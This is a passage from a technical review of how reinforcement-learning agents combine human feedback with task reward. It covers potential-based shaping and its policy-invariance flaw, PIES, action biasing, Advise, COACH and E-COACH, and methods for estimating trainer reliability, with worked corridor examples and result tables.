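| None | −376 ± 51 | 470 ± 83 |
| People who didn't know how the agent represents the game | 401 ± 54 | 677 ± 60 |
| Experts who did | 402 ± 62 | 774 ± 47 |

The volunteers pressed the key on about 1.5% of decisions, or roughly 45 times per run. That is very little feedback for a learner with 84,864 features, and the gain from it is the best evidence in this line of work that a person's irregular feedback can help an agent that also receives a task reward. Results from experts and non-experts did not differ significantly, which Harutyunyan and colleagues read as robustness to the quality of advice. Both groups were trying to help, however, so the experiment doesn't show what bad advice would do. The researchers also did not model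 the delay between an action and a key press. They used a standard technique that spreads each reward over recent steps, and treated the rest of the delay as noise.

The advice in this experiment stopped after five episodes. The program counts a step without a key press as zero advice, so Φ then learned from zeros. For any action that the agent kept taking, Φ would drift back towards zero, and so would the shaping reward. The agent may therefore have been safe from loops simply because the advice had stopped, as in the schemes that fade out the human reward.

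### The flaw in the proof

Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan herself, showed in 2020 that the method is not policy-invariant. If converting the advice into potentials leaves the expected shaping reward equal to the advice, an agent that maximises the shaped reward is maximising the task reward plus the advice. In the corridor example, with a praise-only trainer and γ = 0.99, that agent paces forever.

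The error lies in a time index. Harutyunyan and colleagues added up the shaping rewards from the first step of learning, which leaves −Φ₀(s, a). But an agent that chooses an action at step t is comparing returns from step t onwards, and that sum leaves −Φ_t(s, a), the *current* potential:

shaped Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ_t(s, a)

Starting the table at zero makes the correction unnecessary only for the first action the agent ever takes. After that, the potentials differ between actions, so the agent has to add Φ_t back, as in look-ahead advice.

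The original experiments had not revealed this because the advice in them was helpful. Even so, it is a little surprising that the agent in the grid world reached the goal. The shortest route takes 38 steps and collects about 31.7 in discounted praise at γ = 0.99, while stepping right and left forever collects 50.25. If the reward for reaching the goal is 1, as it was when Behboudian and colleagues repeated the experiment, it is too small to make up the difference, and an agent that maximised its return perfectly would never finish. The agent may have finished because the shaping reward matches the advice only after Φ has settled, and 100 episodes may have been too few for that.

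Behboudian and colleagues tested the method with bad advice on a 2 × 2 grid, where reaching the goal gave 1 and an "expert" gave +1 for moving away from it. In a cell next to the goal, finishing earned 1, while moving away earned 1 immediately and the agent could still reach the goal later. Over 50 runs, the agent with the original method failed to converge to the shortest route, even with more random exploration and a discount factor of only 0.3, which heavily reduced the value of later rewards. An agent that added Φ_t back did converge.

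However, when the advice in the same grid was good, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to Φ changing during learning. It becomes more negative with each piece of praise, so the potential that the agent adds back is more negative than the one that determined its earlier rewards.

A single key press in the corridor shows this. Suppose both tables start at zero, β is 0.5, and the trainer praises the agent's first step right from state 1. Φ(1, right) becomes −0.5. The shaping reward used the old potential, which was zero, so the agent's shaped estimate is still zero. When the agent next visits state 1, its corrected value is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for stepping right and 0 for stepping left, so it avoids the step the trainer praised.

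Once both tables have converged, the mismatch disappears. The shaped Q-value then contains the expected advice, and adding Φ removes exactly that amount, so the corrected method satisfies the theorem by cancelling all of the person's advice.

### Advice that guides choices and then fades

Behboudian and colleagues proposed an alternative that leaves the reward alone, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES). The agent learns one table, Q, from the task reward only, and learns Φ from the negated advice as before. It then takes the action with the highest value of

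Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The minus sign cancels the negation of the advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero, after which the agent ignores Φ. Since the advice never enters Q, the agent has no false rewards to unlearn when ξ reaches zero.

The agent found the shortest route on the 2 × 2 grid when given bad advice. With good advice, it learned slightly faster than an unadvised agent on that grid, and clearly faster on the 20 × 20 grid and in the pole-balancing task. Behboudian and colleagues concluded that the method met all their goals for an ideal method.

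However, they chose C according to the quality of the advice. On the small grid they tried values of 5, 10, 20 and 50, and used 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. A designer who knew that the advice was bad would leave it out. When the adviser's quality is unknown, a long fade prolongs the effect of bad advice and a short one removes good advice too early. Griffith and colleagues had the same difficulty with the decay rate of their weight.

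The agent can also loop while the weight is high. Q-values add, so an action's value on the task reward plus ξ times its value on the advice equals its value on the combined reward R + ξA. Until the weight fades, the agent is therefore trying to maximise task reward plus human reward. In the praise-only corridor at γ = 0.99, pacing is optimal as long as the praise is worth more than about 0.21, so with C = 100 an agent that acted optimally at each weight would pace for about the first 80 episodes.

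The two-network agent of Arakawa and colleagues also kept feedback out of its Q-values, but it avoided this problem because it added only the *next* predicted response. Behboudian and colleagues see an advantage in their agent weighing the long-term consequences of following advice. That is useful if the adviser means the rewards as incentives, but it exposes the agent to loops if the adviser is commenting on single steps.

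### Whether potential-based shaping helps a policy-gradient learner

The learners discussed so far choose actions by comparing values. Many modern systems instead use policy-gradient methods, which store the policy as a set of adjustable numbers. After an episode, the learner adjusts these numbers to make actions that were followed by high returns more likely. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) proved in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that potential-based shaping leaves the average update of such a learner unchanged and that it can make individual updates more variable.

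If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, shaping changes the return from state s by −Φ(s), whatever action the agent took there. The policy gradient update multiplies the return by the gradient of the action's log-probability. This gradient averages to zero over the policy's actions in a state, because their probabilities always add up to 1. Since −Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, its contribution to the update also averages to zero.

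For example, suppose that in state 2 of the corridor, with γ = 0.9, the policy steps right or left with equal probability and behaves optimally afterwards. Suppose also that a logistic function of one parameter gives the probability of stepping right. The update to that parameter is half the return when the agent steps right and minus half the return when it steps left.

| Potential of state 2 | Update after right | Update after left | Average update | Standard deviation |
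|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | 5 | −4.05 | 0.475 | 4.525 |
| −1 (minus the distance to the goal) | 5.5 | −4.55 | 0.475 | 5.025 |
| 10 (the state's optimal value) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.475 |

The distance potential rewards moves in the right direction and helps a Q-learner, but it increases the noise here by 11%. A potential close to the value of the state removes most of the noise. Policy-gradient learners commonly subtract an estimate of the state's value from the return to reduce noise, so those that already do this have little to gain from the shaping.

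The result is most discouraging before the agent has ever reached the goal, which is when designers most want help. Every return is zero at that stage, and without shaping the learner doesn't update at all. With a potential of −1 in state 2, the updates are +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel on average, so the shaping adds noise but no information about which actions are better. If the designer doesn't reset the potential to zero when an episode runs out of time, the updates do carry information, but Grześ showed that the optimal policy may then change.

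Gupta and colleagues present this result as the counterpart of Wiewiora's equivalence, under which shaping a Q-learner only changes its starting estimates. Potential-based shaping can still be useful under both results. Good starting estimates can save a Q-learner a great deal of exploration, and a potential that reduces noise lets a policy-gradient learner take larger steps safely. The proof about average updates also assumes that returns run to the end of the episode. A learner that cuts returns off after n steps receives γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s) in shaping, so the potential of the state it has reached gives it information about rewards it has not yet seen.

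State-action potentials behave differently because −Φ(s, a) depends on the action and so doesn't average out. With the earlier potentials of 2 for right and 0 for left, the returns in state 2 are 8 for right and 8.1 for left. The average update is (4 − 4.05) / 2 = −0.025, which pushes the policy away from the goal. The learner has to add the potential back, which on average restores the unshaped update. *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a way for policy-gradient algorithms to use advice that favours particular actions. It also includes a proof that advice which is the same for every action in a state preserves the optimal policy, even when that policy is random.

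The alternative that Gupta and colleagues propose is to let the task reward decide how much of the advice to use. The learner trains on a mixture such as

f(s, a) + w₁ × task reward + w₂ × advice

where f is an additional function that the program also learns. An outer loop adjusts f and the weights to maximise the *task* reward earned by the resulting policy. If the advice leads the agent astray, the outer loop can set w₂ to zero. Ignoring good advice could be an equally good solution by this measure, so Gupta and colleagues add a small penalty on the discount factor, which favours mixtures that tell the agent quickly whether an action was right.

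They report consistently good performance with both helpful and misleading advice. But the method's safety depends on the outer loop finding good weights and on the inner learner converging for each mixture, which they assume. The outer loop also needs some task reward to tell good advice from bad, so it would have little information in a task where the agent almost never succeeds.

### Can advice be arbitrary and harmless?

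According to Bahrpeyma, three papers by Forbes and colleagues from 2024 and 2025 identify broader classes of shaping that preserve the optimal policy. He also says that some potentials that seem to change over time are fixed functions of a larger state, which might include the agent's current step in a plan. Extending the state as far as possible almost completely answers whether any feedback can be a potential.

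Let h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on be any signals at all, in the order the agent receives them. Define the potential at step t as the running total of past signals, each scaled up by 1/γ for every step since it arrived:

Φ_t = h_{t−1}/γ + h_{t−2}/γ² + … + h₀/γᵗ

Any sequence of human feedback h_t, however inconsistent, can be written as γΦ_{t+1} − Φ_t by setting Φ_0 = 0 and Φ_{t+1} = (Φ_t + h_t)/γ. The formula with two time indices therefore doesn't rule out any feedback. The optimal policy is protected by the condition that the potential is zero at the end of the path, which a running total of praise doesn't meet. Restoring the guarantee requires a final reward of −Φ, which cancels all the feedback the trainer gave.

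In the undiscounted corridor, an agent that paced for 50 laps and then walked to the goal would collect 53 in praise along the way and lose 53 on arrival. It would end with the task reward of 10, the same as an agent that walked straight there. An agent that never reached the goal would keep its praise, so the task also needs a time limit at which the program subtracts the accumulated praise.

How a learner responds to this depends on what it can observe. If it uses complete returns, every action in a given situation changes the return by the same amount, the negative of the praise already received, so the feedback has no effect on average. If it learns one step at a time from a table of positions, praised steps look attractive, but all the accumulated praise is subtracted at the step into the goal, which then looks very bad. Adding the running total of praise to the state would remove that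 error, but it would also multiply the number of states, and the agent would need far more experience to fill in its table.

The two aims therefore conflict when feedback is used as an added reward. The theorem, and the stronger version that Jenner and colleagues proved, imply that any signal that is safe in every task must add up to the same amount whatever the agent does. Such a signal cannot change what a perfect maximiser does, only what an imperfect learner tries first and how noisy its estimates are.

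The wider class that Skalse and colleagues described does contain persuasive signals, but a designer can't pick them out without knowing the optimal actions, and arbitrary advice will often fall outside the class. The remaining options accept arbitrary advice but limit its effect in other ways. Behboudian and colleagues fade its weight, while Gupta and colleagues check its results against the task reward. When either method works as intended, the person has no lasting influence on the final policy. Someone who disagrees with the task reward, like the users of Gajcin and colleagues' method, would need a method without the guarantee.

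## Feedback read as a judgement of the action instead of a reward

The theorem of Ng and colleagues limits what a designer can safely add to a reward. It doesn't apply to a learner that uses "right" and "wrong" only to choose its actions, and Bahrpeyma doesn't count such methods as additive shaping. Such a learner's Q-values come from the task reward alone. Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-values however the agent picks its actions, provided that it keeps trying all of them.

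The condition therefore applies to the agent's exploration instead of the form of the feedback. If it holds, the agent can learn the correct Q-values, but bad advice can still lead it to choose the wrong actions. The agent eventually behaves optimally only if the feedback mostly points to the right actions or the task reward comes to outweigh the feedback.

### Eight ways to combine human and task reward

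TAMER produces a model H that predicts the trainer's response to any action. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the best way to use such a model in an agent that goes on to learn from a task reward. They compared eight methods. Two put H into the reward, either directly or as a difference of potentials. Three put it into the Q-function, as its starting values, as an extra input feature, or as a term added to every Q-value. The other three change the agent's choice of action. One of them gives the agent an additional action that means "do whatever H rates highest". Another, action biasing, takes the action with the highest value of

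Q(s, a) + B × H(s, a)

where B is a weight. The last, control sharing, takes the action that H rates highest with probability B and otherwise chooses as usual.

The best combined agent beat both an agent with only the trainer's feedback and one with only the task reward. Knox and Stone's follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), let the trainer step in while the agent was already learning from the task reward. This time, action biasing and control sharing clearly performed best, and changing how the agent chose actions consistently worked better than changing what it learned.

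The corridor suggests why. If a trainer praises steps to the right and ignores steps to the left, adding the praise to the reward makes pacing worth about 50 at γ = 0.99. In state 2, action biasing with a weight of 1 raises the score of stepping right from 10 to 11 and leaves stepping left at 9.8. With action biasing, the praise affects each decision separately and doesn't add up over a loop.

Both methods still need a weight. Knox and Stone developed a way to vary H's influence over time and between states, while Griffith and colleagues used the weight that rises with each comment and decays otherwise. In action biasing, the size of H also has to suit the size of the Q-values. Control sharing doesn't depend on the size of H, but it follows either the trainer or the Q-values on each step, so it can't weigh the two against each other.

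### Advise: how likely is it that this action is right?

Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise, uses the labels a trainer has given an action to calculate the probability that the action is optimal, instead of converting those labels into reward.

Suppose a trainer has labelled one action in one state "right" r times and "wrong" w times, and that each label is correct with probability C, independently of the others. If the action is optimal, the probability of these labels is proportional to Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ. If it is not, the probability is proportional to (1 − C)ʳCʷ. Assume that both cases were equally likely before the trainer said anything. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is optimal is the first expression divided by the sum of the two. Dividing everything by Cʷ(1 − C)ʷ leaves only the difference D = r − w:

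P(optimal) = Cᴰ / (Cᴰ + (1 − C)ᴰ)

At C = 0.8, two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones (D = 2) give a probability of 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, whether the trainer said "right" twice or said "right" five times and "wrong" three times. At C = 0.55, the same D gives only 0.60, and the agent needs a D of about 14 to be as sure. At C = 0.5, the probability is always 0.5. The feedback likelihood L doesn't appear in the formula because Advise treats silence as no evidence.

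The formula also works for a trainer who is usually wrong, provided the agent knows that C is below 0.5. At C = 0.3, a D of −4 gives a probability of 0.97 that the action is *right*. An agent that wrongly assumed a C of 0.8 would calculate a probability of 0.004 from the same labels, so the feedback would mislead it.

In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues made the stronger assumption that only one action is optimal in each state. Labels on one action are then evidence about the others, and the weight of action a becomes

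C^(D of a) × (1 − C)^(sum of D over the other actions)

The agent divides these weights by their total to get a feedback policy, π_F. With four actions and C = 0.8, a single "right" raises the probability of the labelled action from 0.25 to 0.57 and lowers each of the others to 0.14. A single "wrong" lowers the labelled action to 0.08 and raises each of the others to 0.31, so under this assumption a "right" gives the agent more information than a "wrong".

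The agent learns from the task reward by Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a probability distribution for each Q-value instead of a single estimate. By sampling from these distributions, it estimates how likely each action is to have the highest value, which gives a second policy, π_R. It then multiplies the two:

π(s, a) ∝ π_R(s, a) × π_F(s, a)

Suppose that in state 2 of the corridor the agent's own experience favours left by 0.6 to 0.4, and the trainer has once judged the step right to be correct, which gives a feedback policy of 0.8 for right and 0.2 for left. Multiplying the two policies gives 0.12 for left and 0.32 for right, so after normalising, the agent steps right with probability 0.73. If the trainer has given no feedback on a state, π_F is the same for every action and the agent relies on its experience.

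The product is the correct way to combine two sources of evidence that are independent given the right answer. One reviewer objected that it gives both sources equal weight, even if one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues replied that each policy already includes its own uncertainty, because π_F becomes flat as C approaches 0.5. That is true for the feedback, but Bayesian Q-learning tends to become certain too quickly. They corrected for this with an exploration parameter, so Advise still needed some tuning by hand for each game.

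In the praise-only corridor, every lap of pacing adds "correct" labels to the steps right and none to the steps left. The agent becomes more confident that it should go right, so it eventually stops pacing and walks to the goal. Used as a reward, the same praise would encourage it to keep pacing.

Griffith and colleagues argue that, as long as L is above zero and C isn't 0.5, the trainer will eventually have given the agent enough information to choose the optimal action with probability 1. This guarantee is statistical and depends on the trainer matching the model. If the trainer stops, π_F stays fixed while π_R sharpens with experience, so the task reward eventually outweighs the feedback, but only if the agent still tries the actions that the trainer discouraged. At C = 0.8, a D of −10 makes an action about a million times less likely to be optimal than not, and an agent that follows such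 odds will hardly ever test it.

### Tests with a simulated teacher

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping in the small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger described earlier. Pac-Man had two food pellets and one ghost on a 5 × 5 grid, and Frogger had two cars and two water hazards. The penalty for losing was 500 points in both games. The teacher was a program that looked up the optimal action in a table that a person had filled in.

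They tested four settings: ideal feedback, reduced frequency, reduced consistency and a moderate mixture. Each result is the average of 500 runs of 300 episodes. The score is the gain in cumulative reward over Bayesian Q-learning without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible, so a negative score means the feedback lowered the reward.

Readers who look up the original table of scores should know that it conflicts with the paper's text. The table puts L = 0.1 and C = 1.0 under "Reduced Consistency", and L = 1.0 and C = 0.55 under "Reduced Frequency", while the text has them the other way round. The names are probably in the right place and the values swapped. Griffith and colleagues cite the table's worst scores as an example of reduced consistency, and it is hard to see how rare but always correct feedback could do so much damage. The scores below follow that reading, with Pac-Man first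 and Frogger second in each cell:

| Setting | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (L = 1, C = 1) | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.34 / 0.07 | 0.54 / 0.11 | 0.77 / 0.45 |
| Reduced frequency (L = 0.1, C = 1) | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.21 / 0.16 |
| Reduced consistency (L = 1, C = 0.55) | −0.33 / 0.05 | −2.87 / −0.32 | −0.47 / 0 | −0.01 / 0.02 |
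| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | 0.25 / 0.09 | −0.18 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.13 / 0.22 |

Advise gained most when the feedback was perfect and did almost no harm when it was nearly worthless. Action biasing beat it in the moderate Pac-Man case. According to Griffith and colleagues, feedback there was frequent enough that action biasing's overreliance on the trainer gave the agent an extra push towards the goal without causing loops. They warn that the reward-shaping scores are misleading because of infinite loops, which forced them to use a reward of only 1 in Frogger.

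The comparison favours Advise in two ways. Griffith and colleagues tuned the other methods for ideal feedback and kept those settings for the other three cases, but they gave Advise the true value of C each time. They defend this by noting that knowing C wouldn't have told them how to set the size of the human reward or its decay. The simulated teacher's errors were also independent, as the formula assumes.

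A second experiment tested whether changing the reward size would improve action biasing. It compared rewards of 500 and 1,000 with a reward of zero, which is the same as ignoring the trainer. Both large rewards worked well with moderate feedback. At C = 0.55 the best choice was zero, and in Pac-Man a reward of 1,000 made learning much slower than the baseline. The right size therefore depends on the trainer's reliability as well as on the game.

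Advise still learned faster than the baseline in the larger version of Frogger, where the three methods with a decaying weight had almost no effect. It needed no new settings because C describes the trainer and doesn't depend on the size of the task. These results are averages over 160 runs of 50,000 episodes with moderate feedback.

In their last experiment, Griffith and colleagues gave Advise wrong estimates of C, whose true value was 0.8, with L at 0.5. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent learned about as slowly as it did without feedback. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in both games, but they caution that overestimating C can lead to a suboptimal policy, especially when feedback is very infrequent. At an estimate of 1.0, one mistaken "wrong" reduces the probability of a good action to zero. The agent stops taking that action, so the trainer has no chance to correct the label. The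 agent tries it again only after the trainer has also rejected the alternatives, which happens quickly when the trainer comments on half of all actions. Griffith and colleagues recommend an estimate slightly above the true value, but this is difficult to choose without knowing that value.

Reviewers of the paper found the two games too easy and questioned whether the gains justified so much extra information, since a few complete demonstrations would give the agent a good starting policy. Griffith and colleagues replied that criticising single actions can be easier than demonstrating a whole task well, and that people don't always know what to do.

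### Tests with human teachers

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues replaced the simulated teacher with 26 volunteers in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015). They watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man games played by the experimenters, and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after every move, which gave them time to respond. Everyone judged the same moves. A Q-learner with γ = 0.9 then played 1,000 games using each person's labels.

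The learner used the simpler formula, in which several actions can be good, with C fixed at 0.7 for everyone. Its score is the average expected reward over the 1,000 games, so it mostly measures how quickly the agent learned. Q-learning eventually solved both boards without help.

| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
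| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

Cederborg and colleagues expected people to do worse than the simulated teacher, but the people did better. The simulated teacher knew a single policy that always won and rejected moves that differed from it, including moves from other winning strategies. People approved of several good strategies. The result therefore shows a weakness in a teacher who recognises only one optimal action, and is less informative about how human labels would compare with those of a teacher who knew all the good moves.

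The published confidence intervals are narrow (±1.1 for the score of 462) because they are calculated with each person's 30 learning runs as separate samples. Treating each of the 26 people as one sample would widen the intervals to at most about ±6 on the first board and ±22 on the second. The leads over the simulated teacher, 18 and 41 points, would still be larger than these margins.

People gave no label about 30% of the time. Treating silence as "good" improved learning, even with labels from people who had been told that silence meant "bad". Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people may naturally stay silent when they have no complaint. They also note that the moves in the videos were much better than random ones, so a learner would benefit from copying them whatever the teacher thought. An artificial data set with every recorded move labelled "good" worked significantly better than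 one with every move labelled "bad".

This experiment tested the labels but not live training. The teachers finished labelling before the agent started learning, so they couldn't react to its mistakes, tire of it or change their standards as it improved.

### Feedback that depends on what the learner usually does

Advise adds up labels from all of training as if people judged actions by the same standard throughout. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) presented evidence that the standard varies. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as quickly as possible without crossing the green ones. Some participants were told their dog was already "good" at this, others that it was "alright" or "bad", and all of them saw examples of each.

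The dogs followed a script. For two episodes, a bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third episode every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50, and their ratings of the first step in that episode depended on the dog's past:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
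|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People whose dog had been bad praised the step, while the others disapproved of the same step in the same place. The bad group differed significantly from each of the other groups (p < 0.01), but the alright and good groups did not differ detectably from each other. The test was small and covered only one step, and the experimenters had told participants how able their dog was. But fatigue cannot explain a change from praise to disapproval, whereas it could explain earlier findings that trainers give less feedback over time.

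In Advise, old labels still count after the trainer's judgement changes. Suppose a trainer praises the detour ten times while the agent is still crossing the green tiles, then starts to disapprove once the agent can do better. The agent needs ten "wrong" labels to return D to zero.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage of an action under the learner's current policy, meaning how much better the action is than what the learner would usually do. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, if an agent goes left or right with equal probability in states 1 and 2, the value of state 2 is about 7.6. Stepping right from there is worth 10, so its advantage is 2.4, while stepping left has an advantage of −2.4. Once the agent always goes right, the value of state 2 rises to 10, so the advantage of stepping right falls to zero and that of stepping left becomes −1.9.

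A trainer who responds in this way stops praising an action once the agent has adopted it, and gives stronger feedback for larger improvements. The trainer also praises a mediocre action in a poor learner and punishes it in a good one. MacGlashan and colleagues call this last strategy "policy shaping", but it is unrelated to Griffith and colleagues' method of the same name. Animal trainers use all three strategies.

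With feedback of this kind, an agent that keeps to its current policy also gets no net praise, on average, from any loop, because the advantages of the actions in a state, weighted by how often the agent takes them, always add up to zero.

### COACH and its guarantee

The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH. It is a policy-gradient learner, and after each step it changes the numbers θ that define its policy:

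θ ← θ + α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

where f is the trainer's feedback and the last term is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. An ordinary policy-gradient learner would use an estimate of the advantage in place of f. If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH follows the same gradient and converges to a local optimum of the reward the trainer has in mind.

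This guarantee requires the trainer to know the learner's policy and work out the long-term value of each action under it. MacGlashan and colleagues say that in practice the trainer estimates the policy by watching the learner. The sign of their participants' feedback fits the theory, but the results of Ho and colleagues' dog experiments fit it less well. Participants in those experiments were still rewarding correct steps after seven days of perfect behaviour, although the advantage of a fully learned action is zero.

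MacGlashan and colleagues trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to perform five behaviours, such as following a ball and backing away from it. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, COACH credited feedback to the action taken about 0.2 seconds (six steps) earlier, and spread some of it over the steps before that. The trainer could also give feedback of +4, which was credited to actions much further back.

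With COACH, the robot learned each behaviour in under two minutes. To teach it to go to a cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow a ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and rewarded it with +4 on arrival. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned only the three simpler behaviours. One failure occurred because TAMER treats feedback as a number to predict. The robot had received a burst of rapid rewards for staying still near the ball, and a later single reward for the same behaviour lowered the predicted value, so the robot moved away. These results are qualitative, and the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew which strategies COACH could exploit.

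COACH has no task reward, although MacGlashan and colleagues expected one would be easy to add. A version for neural networks, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), limits f to −1, 0 or 1, so feedback gives only the direction of the change. The convergence argument requires feedback to average out to the advantage, and feedback this coarse may not. The suitable delay was also different, at one step of just over a second compared with six steps of 33 milliseconds in the original.

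Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found a different weakness in COACH, which gives early and late steps the same weight and so behaves as if γ were 1. In their example, an agent can go left to collect about 14 in total after a delay, or right to collect 10 sooner. Left is better only when γ is above 0.6, but COACH prefers left at any γ. Their abstract lists advantage feedback among the cases where COACH can be suboptimal, but in the body of the paper they accept that COACH should converge with that feedback.

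Their alternative, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ and credits each piece of feedback to every earlier action in the episode. They prove that it converges for advantage feedback, for feedback that equals the task reward, and for "policy feedback", which is 1 when the action matches the trainer's target policy and 0 otherwise.

The proof for policy feedback doesn't cover tasks that end. E-COACH maximises the discounted sum of feedback, and the proof assumes that the target policy collects 1 on every step forever. In the corridor at γ = 0.99, the target policy collects only 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 before it reaches the goal, while pacing from state 0 collects 50.25. Because E-COACH credits feedback to all earlier actions, it treats the judgement as a reward again, and looping can score higher than reaching the goal. The problem didn't show up in the paper's 10 × 10 grid world,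 where E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback and TAMER did badly with feedback that equalled the task reward.

### When nobody knows how reliable the trainer is

Advise needs to know C before training starts, and a real trainer doesn't come with this number. Wei and colleagues kept the requirement when they extended the method to tasks with too many states for a table. In Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz's *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, a neural network estimates the probability y that an action is optimal, and training adjusts y to make the trainer's labels as likely as possible. The likelihood of a "right" label is

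y × C + (1 − y) × (1 − C)

At C = 0.75, this never falls below 0.25, so a single mistaken label can't force a large change in the network. Wei and colleagues also limit how far the network's output can move from 0.5 and tighten the limit as training goes on. The task reward therefore eventually determines the agent's behaviour, but the designer has to choose how fast to tighten the limit, much as with the fading weights of the earlier methods.

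They tested this on a simulated robot arm with a pretrained agent as the teacher, and compared it with deep Q-learning and with the two-network agent of Arakawa and colleagues. Across 100 random draws of the settings, their method learned significantly faster than both when every label was correct. When 75% of the labels were correct, its lead was not significant. At 60%, it did slightly but not significantly worse than no feedback, while the two-network agent did significantly worse than no feedback.

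Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a separate C for each of several trainers during training. The program uses its current estimates of the trainers' reliability to work out how likely each action is to be optimal, then compares each trainer's labels with those probabilities to revise the estimates. It repeats these two steps.

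Labels alone can't always show which action the trainer wants. In a state with two actions, a trainer with a C of 0.2 who wants the agent to go right gives the same pattern of labels as one with a C of 0.8 who wants it to go left. Erskine and colleagues start from the policy learned from the task reward when judging which action is optimal, so the agent's own experience can distinguish the two cases. Other trainers can also help distinguish them.

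They tested the estimate in Pac-Man with a true C of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. Agents that always assumed 0.8 did badly when that was wrong, while agents that estimated C did well in all four cases. Agents that assumed 0.8 when it was true did best, so estimating C works slightly less well than using the true value when it is already known.

The second part of the method reduces the amount of feedback, which Erskine and colleagues say Advise needs in large quantities. After an episode, the agent asks about only the actions whose optimality is most uncertain, given both the labels and its own experience. They combined this with four simulated trainers whose C was 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and measured how long simulated diabetes patients spent in a healthy range of blood glucose:

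| Simulated patient | No feedback | Questions at random | Questions where uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the gain came from having feedback at all. Choosing which questions to ask helped most in tasks with few routes to success, such as a frozen lake that the agent could cross only through narrow gaps. In more open tasks, asking at random worked about as well.

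All of these trainers were altered copies of a trained agent, and Erskine and colleagues leave data from real people to future work. A single number per trainer may not be enough to describe real feedback. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people rated agents in three games, and they often gave very different ratings to nearly identical moments in the same recording.

Repeated errors are a bigger problem than varying ones. Cederborg and colleagues note that someone who misjudges an action once is likely to misjudge it again, but the formula treats each label as independent evidence. If the corridor trainer has a C of 0.8 and its only mistake is always praising the step left from state 2, Advise gives that step a 0.999 probability of being optimal after five labels. The trainer also correctly praises the step right from state 1, so the agent moves back and forth between the two states for as long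 as the labels outweigh what it has learned from the task reward.
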